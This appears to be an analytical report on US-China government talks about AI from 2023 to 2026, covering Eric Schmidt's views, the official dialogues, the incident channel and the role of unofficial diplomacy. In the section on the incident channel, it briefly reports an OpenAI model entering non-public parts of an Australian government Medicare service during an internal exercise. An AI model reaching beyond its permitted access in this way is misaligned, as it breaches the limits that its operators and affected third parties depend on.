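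Schmidt's estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China have changed more than his language about enemies. In October 2023, he said the United States was leading. In an undated Bloomberg interview about a new book, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind but that he was "now wrong". The Harvard Crimson reported that he told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind China. In May 2026, however, he put the gap at less than six months and recalled having thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind.

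If Schmidt remembered correctly, he thought China was further behind in AI in the spring of 2025 than he had the previous autumn, although DeepSeek had released its R1 model in between. He was speaking on stage and didn't explain how he measured the gap, so his remarks are better evidence of his outlook at the time than of the state of Chinese AI.

### Conviction, circumstance or interest

Schmidt may simply believe in both competition and guardrails. At Harvard in 2024, he said that even a few months' lead in AI could matter a great deal, and he also called for an agreement to restrict automatic weapons. His commission had opposed a ban on such weapons, but a person can oppose giving them up unilaterally and still want both countries to limit them. Kissinger and Allison interpreted the Cold War in much the same way.

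This explains most of what Schmidt has said about China, but not why he was so reluctant to see American companies regulated. Without limits on those companies, Washington would have little to trade for limits on Chinese ones.

Schmidt's view may have changed as China caught up, since someone who no longer expects to hold a rival back has more reason to negotiate with it. His opinion of the chip limits did change. He told the Harvard audience that they had "worked for a while", and by 2026 he thought they were failing. But in 2019, when he thought the United States was ahead, he was already telling Fu that China was not an enemy. And in March 2025, after saying that China had got around the limits, he was still proposing tighter control of chips.

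Some of Schmidt's financial interests could explain his positions better than others. The Chinese fund is unlikely to explain them, since $17 million was about one three-hundredth of the value of his Alphabet stock. His American holdings are large enough to matter, and they are consistent with his support for public spending on AI and his opposition to regulation. They are also consistent with his worry about Chinese open-weight models, which compete with the closed models that Anthropic sells, though the security risk he describes is real regardless of who profits from pointing it out. His American holdings don't obviously explain why he went to Shanghai to call for an alliance.

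Gary Rieschel, an investor in Chinese technology companies who belonged to a China policy group that Schmidt convened in 2020, told Northrop that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere". He may well be, but his interests could still influence what he believes.

The commission's records might show whether China's progress changed Schmidt's mind. EPIC's lawsuit forced the commission to disclose thousands of pages. If Schmidt was urging his staff in 2019 or 2020 to consider talks with Beijing, China's catching up can't have led him to the idea. If he raised it only with his Chinese hosts, he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear. Full recordings from Shanghai and San Francisco would help check that.

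Testing whether Schmidt's investments influence his positions would require knowing when he made them. A dated list would show, for instance, whether he began to worry about open-weight models before or after he invested in Anthropic. His disclosure form covers only his time on the commission, and as a private citizen he doesn't have to file another. A more practical test would be whether he supports a binding rule that costs his own companies money, such as mandatory safety tests that could delay an Anthropic or Google model. If he did, and asked Beijing to accept the same rule, his calls for guardrails would be much harder to attribute to self-interest.

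## What the two governments agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

No published agreement between Washington and Beijing limits what an AI company in either country may build. Their leaders have agreed to hold talks on AI, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, and to set up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Both governments put all three agreements in writing. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions, but he said so in a television interview rather than a written statement.

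### San Francisco and Geneva

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. In its readout, the White House said the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks about the dangers of advanced AI and how to make it safer. Beijing's readout listed government talks on AI among several areas for dialogue, along with cooperation against drug trafficking, but gave no detail on what the AI talks would cover.

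Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, a diplomat who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His department handles relations with the United States and does not usually negotiate on technical questions of AI governance, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

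The delegations were mismatched more in who led them than in who attended. China's science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator all took part in supporting roles. In Geopolitechs's view, Beijing treated the talks much like earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped steady the overall relationship. If that is right, the two delegations came to Geneva for different purposes, because the Americans wanted a specialized channel on safety, misuse and security.

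The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", which probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the export controls on chips. In separate readouts, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project or rules.

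The readouts show that the two governments also disagreed over who should set the rules for other countries. Beijing wanted the United Nations to play the central role, and wanted rules and standards based on broad agreement among countries. Washington did not endorse a central role for the UN, and preferred to speak of building "global consensus" rather than of rules. Still, the two governments co-sponsored each other's non-binding General Assembly resolutions on AI that year.

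Both governments said in Geneva that they wanted to continue the talks, and they later agreed to a second round. There is no sign that it took place before Biden left office.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time on 16 November 2024, in Lima. The White House announced that the two had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China included the statement in its own readout, making it one of the few substantive statements on AI that both governments have published in nearly the same words. Geopolitechs describes it as the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

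The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each country is still free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, suggest targets or advise the person who decides. Under its wording, a president with three minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would still be in control.

Official talks on AI then stopped for well over a year. Geopolitechs found the Trump administration lukewarm about restarting them, though many people had expected Trump to do so when he returned to office in January 2025. The two governments spent more of their time on chip exports and access to computing power. The administration was also openly hostile to global rules, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

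### Trump in Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and this time the Chinese government was more specific than the US government. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, told a reporter at a regular briefing on 19 May that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments.

Two days earlier, in its own account, the *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the White House said that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and announced a series of trade deals. But it had still not formally announced a dialogue on AI when Geopolitechs wrote, after Guo's briefing. American confirmation came from two television interviews, and the two men who gave them seemed to be describing different things.

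Bret Baier of Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. "That could be," Trump said, but added that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". A moment later he said that "we want to have some guardrails". He talked much longer about the American lead in AI and the power plants that AI companies were building.

Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He linked this to the recent jump in what American models could do, and named Anthropic's Mythos. He said China was substantially behind but had a very advanced industry. Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists is a narrower goal than limiting what the two governments themselves do with AI, and Bessent did not mention any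 such limit.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks began four months later. According to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a second-hand account on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, Reuters reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety risks in the middle of the month and that Bessent would lead for the United States. Asked about this on 7 September, China's Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides were in communication on AI.

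On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic and trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end, which says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The AP also reported that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the talks left out export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese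 delegation had used earlier AI talks in Geneva to protest against those controls.

China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting on 24 September. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesman called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was not the first overall, because the two governments had met in Geneva more than two years earlier. The phrase shows that AI had moved to a different part of each government. Security officials and diplomats had run the 2024 talks, but now a finance minister and a vice-premier were running them as part of a negotiation about tariffs. Bessent and He were much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, but neither was a specialist in AI.

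Xi was in the United States on a state visit from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI. The White House published one that night. It was in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, and Beijing followed on 26 September with a list of eight "deliverables and understandings". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the two passages on AI together. They are very close, but they differ in several places:

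| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

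The difference in names is less important than it looks. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, not only for AI that surpasses people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not include that agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Neither text suggests that the dialogue covers only future systems.

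The White House may have overstated progress on the AI dialogue by calling it "established". In the same fact sheet, it said that a new Board of Trade had begun operating that week, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry later dated the board's first meeting to 13 November. Beijing said the two sides had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, which was probably the safer description. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

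Neither text's passage on AI names a particular risk or mentions limits, tests or inspections. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't repeat the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons either. It puts AI seventh of eight items.

Below the eight items, Xinhua reports that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the list does not specify how the two would work together. For example, an incident in which a military drone with a faulty AI system crossed a border could fall under either.

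Neither president presented the September agreement as the start of joint rules. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report from November. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue would be enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel, Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called the dialogue with Washington "integral to" a constructive US-China relationship, and Beijing seems to have seen the Geneva talks in a similar way. The two governments still disagreed about the UN, as they had two years earlier under the previous US president.

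### What officials said about the agenda

The published texts give so little detail that most of what is known about the dialogue's content comes from Bessent. However, his statements describe what the American side hoped for, and are sometimes hard to reconcile with the texts.

On 3 October, a week after both governments said they would establish an incident channel, Axios still described it as something Washington was going to propose. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) was based on an interview with Bessent. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit, or the presidents may have agreed only on the principle, with the Americans still to propose how the channel would work.

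Chinese officials disclosed even less. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the "competent department", without saying which one that was, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva. Her answer and the Commerce Ministry's statement of 24 September both suggest that it no longer did, but neither ministry has publicly named the body in charge.

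On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description of the two governments' dialogue in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. The Treasury released the text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but it gives only the American position. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the governments' dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

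EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, pointed out that none of this work appears in China's public summary. Beijing may well have accepted all of it in private, but publicly it has accepted an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 19 November, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies could rent the computing power they were unable to buy.

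That same day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to a China News Service report by 曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. She did not say the agreement would affect the summit.

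The leaders met for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the meeting as very friendly. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Trump spoke in his opening remarks about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear program and trade. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for a parallel business meeting, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy.

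Reports of what the presidents agreed on AI give little detail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also says that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, in which both were strongly interested, without defining it. An agreement on guardrails would be a notable change for Trump, who had been reluctant to add any in September. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and so a weak source for the terms of a summit, and the phrase may only be a label for what Bessent described the following day.

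Bessent described the agreement to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions he gave within a few minutes. He first said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

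These are very different commitments. An army that takes the first literally would need a person to take part whenever an AI system picks a target, steers a drone around an obstacle or shoots down an incoming rocket. Many air defenses are useful because they can fire faster than a person can react. The other two would allow all of this without a person taking part, because a general who orders an offensive counts as a human involved in a major military operation. Once somebody had approved the attack, an army could send out thousands of autonomous weapons.

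The word "involved" is also vague, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by watching a screen. In the 2024 Lima statement, the leaders called for human control over a single decision. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but may require less human control. The record of it is also weaker, since both governments published the Lima sentence, while the Shenzhen wording is Bessent's own, from an unscripted interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the human role would work.

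In the same interview, Bessent defended the new chip limits. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced AI chip that China could buy with a license. Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Bessent saw no conflict between any of this and the understanding on military AI, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

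### The November session and the incident channel

Neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue held its promised November session. They had still not given a date for it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and no report of a separate session had surfaced by early December. This is only moderate evidence that the session didn't happen, because Xinhua gave the September talks just one sentence. But China's Commerce Ministry announced the Board of Trade's video meeting six days after holding it, and would have had little reason to hide a similar meeting on AI.

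The governments could also say that they kept the promise in Shenzhen. They had promised an "exchange", which doesn't have to mean a formal session, and Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If the presidents' conversation about superintelligence counts, they met the deadline, but probably without the experts who would have to compare methods of testing models.

Even less is public about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". He noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes pointed out the same gaps and added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after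 receiving an alert. The published agreement doesn't make clear whether the channel is a telephone line, an email address or a list of officials to call.

Bessent has come closest to defining which incidents the governments should report, saying that either should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. In September he had spoken of incidents that could affect national security. Both descriptions are open to interpretation. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. An American model entering a foreign government's computers sounds serious, but no Chinese system was involved and the harm seems to have been small. An official deciding whether to alert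 Beijing would have no published rule to follow.

If the model had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, the company would first have had to notice the intrusion and tell Washington. In May, Bessent said that everything the leading companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary. If that is still true, the warning would have depended on the company's goodwill. Somebody in Washington would then have had to judge the incident serious, find the right counterpart in Beijing, and decide how much to reveal about an unreleased American model. By then, Chinese security officials might already have traced the intrusion to an American address.

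Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reported, that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought they might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could prevent this.

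Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, are still unsettled and will leave them less time to discuss AI.

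## Whether the unofficial efforts led to the official talks

Kissinger and Allison published their appeal to Biden and Xi on 13 October 2023. Thirty-three days later, the two presidents agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The timing suggests that the appeal may have contributed, but it doesn't establish this, because presidents often do things they were recently urged to do, and usually several people have urged them.

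Someone who wanted to credit Kissinger's circle could make any of three claims, each harder to support than the last:

- The circle's efforts came before the official talks. The dates are enough to check this.
- The circle supplied an idea that the governments used, or a contact that they needed. Showing this takes testimony from somebody in government at the time, an internal document, or an idea so distinctive that officials are unlikely to have found it elsewhere.
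- The talks would not have happened without the circle. Showing this takes evidence that the governments were stuck or uninterested until the circle intervened, and that nothing else changed at about the same time.

Beran's comments to NPR about reviving the military talks are a good example of such testimony, because she was in government when her side floated its ideas in unofficial dialogues. Nobody in a comparable position seems to have said anything similar about Kissinger and AI. Even Beran's account wouldn't support the strongest claim, because the ideas started inside the government, which might have found another way to float them.

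### The order of events

| Date | Kissinger's circle | The two governments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Kissinger discusses AI with Wang Yi and meets Xi | Senior officials are already visiting each other again |
| October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison publish their proposal | China publishes its own initiative on governing AI |
| November 2023 | Kissinger dies, two weeks after the summit | Biden and Xi endorse talks on AI |
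| May 2024 | | Officials meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The Mundie–Summers dialogue holds its second meeting | |
| November 2024 | Schmidt and Allison call for cooperation at Harvard | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | The Mundie–Summers dialogue holds its third meeting | |
| May 2026 | Schmidt says that Kissinger's unofficial dialogue "continues" | Trump and Xi agree to start a new dialogue |
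| September 2026 | | The new talks begin, and both governments announce an incident channel |

Kissinger's visit and his article came before the first agreement, so they could have contributed to it. Most of what his friends did afterwards came too late. The second meeting of the Mundie–Summers dialogue took place nearly nine months after Biden and Xi had agreed to talk, and almost three months after their officials had met in Geneva, so neither it nor the third meeting can have caused either event. The first meeting is undated, and could have contributed to the agreement only if CPIFA held it before the San Francisco summit.

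Allison's trip to Beijing in March 2024 also came too late to have led to the official talks. That January, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already discussed "next steps" towards holding AI talks in the spring with Wang Yi, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024).

These later efforts could still have influenced the agreements that followed. For example, the August 2024 meeting came three months before the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons. But Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments must have been working on it by mid-November 2023. The dialogue may have helped near the end of the negotiations, but it did not start them.

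Kissinger's visit came early enough to have led to the official talks, but the administration was already trying to restore contact with Beijing. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held six days before the summit, an official said that this effort had been under way for eight months. It therefore began around March, four months before Kissinger's trip. Sullivan had met Wang three times in those eight months. Three cabinet secretaries had gone to Beijing, and China had sent its vice president, foreign minister and a vice premier to the United States. The governments had also started working-level consultations on several subjects, including arms control.

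Kissinger also wasn't the first American to suggest official talks with China on AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Washington had approached Beijing at various times about military AI and had "gotten burned", according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). American diplomats had come away thinking that the Chinese weren't serious. Kissinger may still have made Beijing more receptive to an idea it had previously dismissed.

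### Where the 2023 proposal came from

Sullivan is the best American source, because he prepared the summit with Wang and oversaw what followed. He has spoken about the AI talks several times since leaving office. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said, "We inaugurated an AI risk dialogue with China." He also said that while in office he had consulted the heads of the leading laboratories, technologists who doubted the hype, investors and academics about AI. Schmidt and Allison could be among the investors and academics, but he named neither. He also didn't credit Kissinger's efforts, though he had an easy opportunity to do so because he now holds a Harvard professorship named after Kissinger.

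This is only modest evidence against Kissinger's influence. Nobody asked Sullivan where the idea had come from, and former officials tend to describe a policy as their own. Still, if Kissinger had made the decisive contribution, it would probably have come up by now.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, don't seem to have said publicly where the proposal originated. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) traced their meeting only to the November summit. Biden gave a more general explanation at his press conference after the summit, saying that wherever he traveled, "every major leader wants to talk about" AI's impact, according to Breaking Defense.

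The administration had its own reasons to propose talks. It was setting up working groups with China on economic and financial issues at the time, and Semafor thought a channel for AI would follow the same pattern. When reporters asked on the November press call whether AI would come up, an official answered only that it was "possible". The official gave the same answer about fentanyl, which became one of the main subjects of the summit, so the answer was probably caution rather than a sign that AI was a late addition.

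The outcome doesn't closely match what Kissinger and Allison had proposed either. The two governments skipped the advisory group that was supposed to come first and went straight to talks between officials. Biden said they would "get our experts together", which sounds a little like the advisory group but could describe almost any talks on a technical subject.

In a January 2024 article, available in English as CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Tsinghua University researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng explained what had made the talks possible. They start with ChatGPT and the open letters in which executives and scientists warned that AI might escape human control, then describe a rush of diplomacy in 2023. The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July, the month of Kissinger's visit, and the UN Secretary-General was already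 proposing an expert body that would draw on the IAEA's experience. Kissinger and Allison suggested an agency like the IAEA three months later, so an official who liked the comparison could have got it elsewhere.

Wang and Zhu give most attention to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at the start of November. China and the United States both signed its declaration, which committed them to identifying shared risks from AI. This made it easier for Xi to endorse AI talks two weeks later, since his government had just expressed much the same concern. But two weeks is very little time to conceive and negotiate a new channel between rival governments. Both presidents' staffs were probably already working on one, so the summit explains the atmosphere around the talks better than it explains the proposal for them.

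Schmidt made a broader claim for his friend at the Nixon Library. He said that Kissinger's books and articles had started "a new chain of thought", because until then "none of us" had been discussing AI's effect on governance and society, according to the Nixon Foundation. That may be true of the technologists Schmidt knew, but the US and Chinese governments were addressing the subject before Kissinger's first essay on it came out in 2018. The Obama White House published a report on how to regulate AI in 2016, and China's State Council issued a national AI plan in 2017 that dealt with risks to social and political stability, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*.

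If the unofficial efforts influenced the official talks, they most likely did so through Wang Yi. He discussed AI with Kissinger in July 2023, worked with Sullivan on U.S.-China relations before the summit, and planned the Geneva talks with him afterwards. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from May 2026, Sullivan recalled that Xi and Wang had seemed in private to understand that AI required some cooperation. "I believe they had a conviction on that and authorized it," he said, though he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

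Kissinger may have strengthened that conviction. He was the one American whom both Xi and Wang had known for decades, and he had discussed AI with at least one of them. But both men were also hearing about AI that year from Chinese scientists, Chinese officials and news about ChatGPT. Sullivan did not say who or what had persuaded them, and only they could. It is plausible that Kissinger helped, but there is no good evidence that the talks depended on him.

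### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is a useful comparison because it had a similar aim and published much more. It began at a forum in July 2019, where Brookings asked the Tsinghua center's chair, a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), the transcript of a joint event.

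The chair was Fu Ying, whom Schmidt and Kissinger met in Beijing that November. By then she had already helped lead the first day-long session, held in Beijing in October (Fu and Allen, 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*), with John Allen leading the American side. The two efforts therefore overlapped, and Kissinger quite possibly learned from Fu's project instead of the other way around.

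Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it at the joint event. The first was that each country was building up its AI with little idea of the other's intentions, which could lead to a conflict neither wanted. He also thought useful norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between two powers before spreading to others, so it made sense to begin with two countries. Kissinger and Allison made the same case four years later.

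The teams met in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. They discussed how AI-enabled weapons identify targets, how such weapons could comply with international law, and how militaries should handle training data. They kept disagreeing over vocabulary, so they decided to compile a glossary. The first six entries, which they discussed in Munich in February 2024, covered terms such as "autonomy" and "lethality". The teams compared the definitions that their governments already used and did not try to agree on new ones.

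By April 2024, Brookings had reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle seven months later. This is better evidence than any available for Kissinger's circle, because the idea is specific, its publication is dated, and the group's leading members are known. Colin Kahl, who had recently headed the American delegation, was previously the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, so he knew the people who would have to approve such a statement.

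Participants and backers differ in how much credit they claim. At the joint event, Kahl said that the principle was one of the dialogue's areas of agreement and that he was "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that one led to the other. A later Brookings commentary, *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, credits five years of these discussions with laying the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, told the event that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". He was almost certainly wrong, because the teams published the glossary in August 2024, when the governments had already been negotiating for at least nine months.

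Officials could also have taken the idea from the US government's own policy. In February 2023, the government published a declaration on the military use of AI that included human control over launching nuclear weapons, according to Wang and Zhu. It dropped the passage from a revised version that November, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting other countries to agree. The US government had therefore publicly adopted the principle 14 months before Brookings reported it as common ground. In the week of the San Francisco summit, the South China Morning Post also reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, according to Semafor.

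That history makes it unlikely that Brookings and Tsinghua gave Washington the idea. They may have helped with Beijing, which was harder to persuade. Sullivan writes that China was skeptical of American proposals to reduce risks and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would visibly set Beijing apart from Moscow. He later said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Chinese experts who had worked through the principle with Americans over several years could tell their own government that the principle wasn't a trap. There is no public record that they did, but it would be a sensible use of an unofficial dialogue. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center describes something close to this in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where he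 writes that such meetings build a consensus among experts "that can eventually support official talks".

A 2024 article on China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, similarly described unofficial dialogues, including this one, as "an important foundation" for official talks. The closest thing to an official Chinese endorsement came from Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington. When Semafor asked him about AI talks just before the 2023 summit, he said that think tanks and experts from both countries had already been discussing AI, but he didn't name any of them.

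The Geneva meeting is the best reason to doubt that the unofficial work had much effect on official practice. After more than four years of joint sessions between experts, the governments still arrived with different expectations. Four people who attended said that the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Brookings' *Roadmap* had warned against exactly that before the meeting. Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China center and takes part in the dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" in a 2026 Brookings podcast and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

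The case for Brookings and Tsinghua is therefore stronger than the case for Kissinger's circle, but it shows only that they probably helped prepare the nuclear statement. Shanahan credits years of unofficial talks with making the statement possible, but took part in a different dialogue. Two or more groups were working on the same principle, so any one of them is less likely to have been indispensable. Sullivan, who negotiated the statement, calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments. R. David Edelman, another participant in unofficial talks, told Hass that an unofficial dialogue can never claim "more access than a Track I" and can only hope to contribute better ideas.

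Kissinger had one advantage over the Brookings group, a private conversation with Xi, but less is known about that conversation than about any other part of his effort.

### Mythos and the talks of 2026

The second round of official talks is much easier to explain. Sullivan told the incoming Trump team that it should continue the dialogue, but the new administration "didn't seem particularly interested". In May 2026, shortly before Trump went to Beijing, Sullivan said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the same newspaper that they had quietly explored reviving the talks because the debut of Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed both governments.

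Scott Bessent seems to have turned the alarm into policy. After meeting the heads of America's largest banks about their vulnerabilities, he advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. He also warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the time of the Beijing summit, he was leading the American preparations for talks, and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was involved on the Chinese side, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. The worry about banks helps explain why finance officials took over the dialogue.

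The timing favors this explanation over one based on unofficial diplomacy, because steady appeals can't by themselves explain a sudden change. Kissinger's friends had been calling for talks throughout Trump's first year back in office. The Mundie–Summers dialogue met five weeks after his inauguration, and Schmidt made his appeal in Shanghai that July. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also kept meeting, reaching 14 rounds by June 2026. None of this produced official talks for more than a year. Then a new model appeared, and within weeks the White House was discussing both how to regulate such models and whether to talk to China about them. The White House had spent more than a year denouncing that kind of regulation, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*.

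Chinese interest in talks predated the alarm over Mythos, so the model explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. Sun writes that Trump and Xi had already said at their 2025 meeting in Busan that they would pursue cooperation on AI. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a revival of official talks, and the following month Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI's newsletter recorded both appeals in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Mythos still seems to have made the matter more pressing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed with it "to the point of despair". Just before the summit, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited it as evidence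 that AI's risks had become a global issue.

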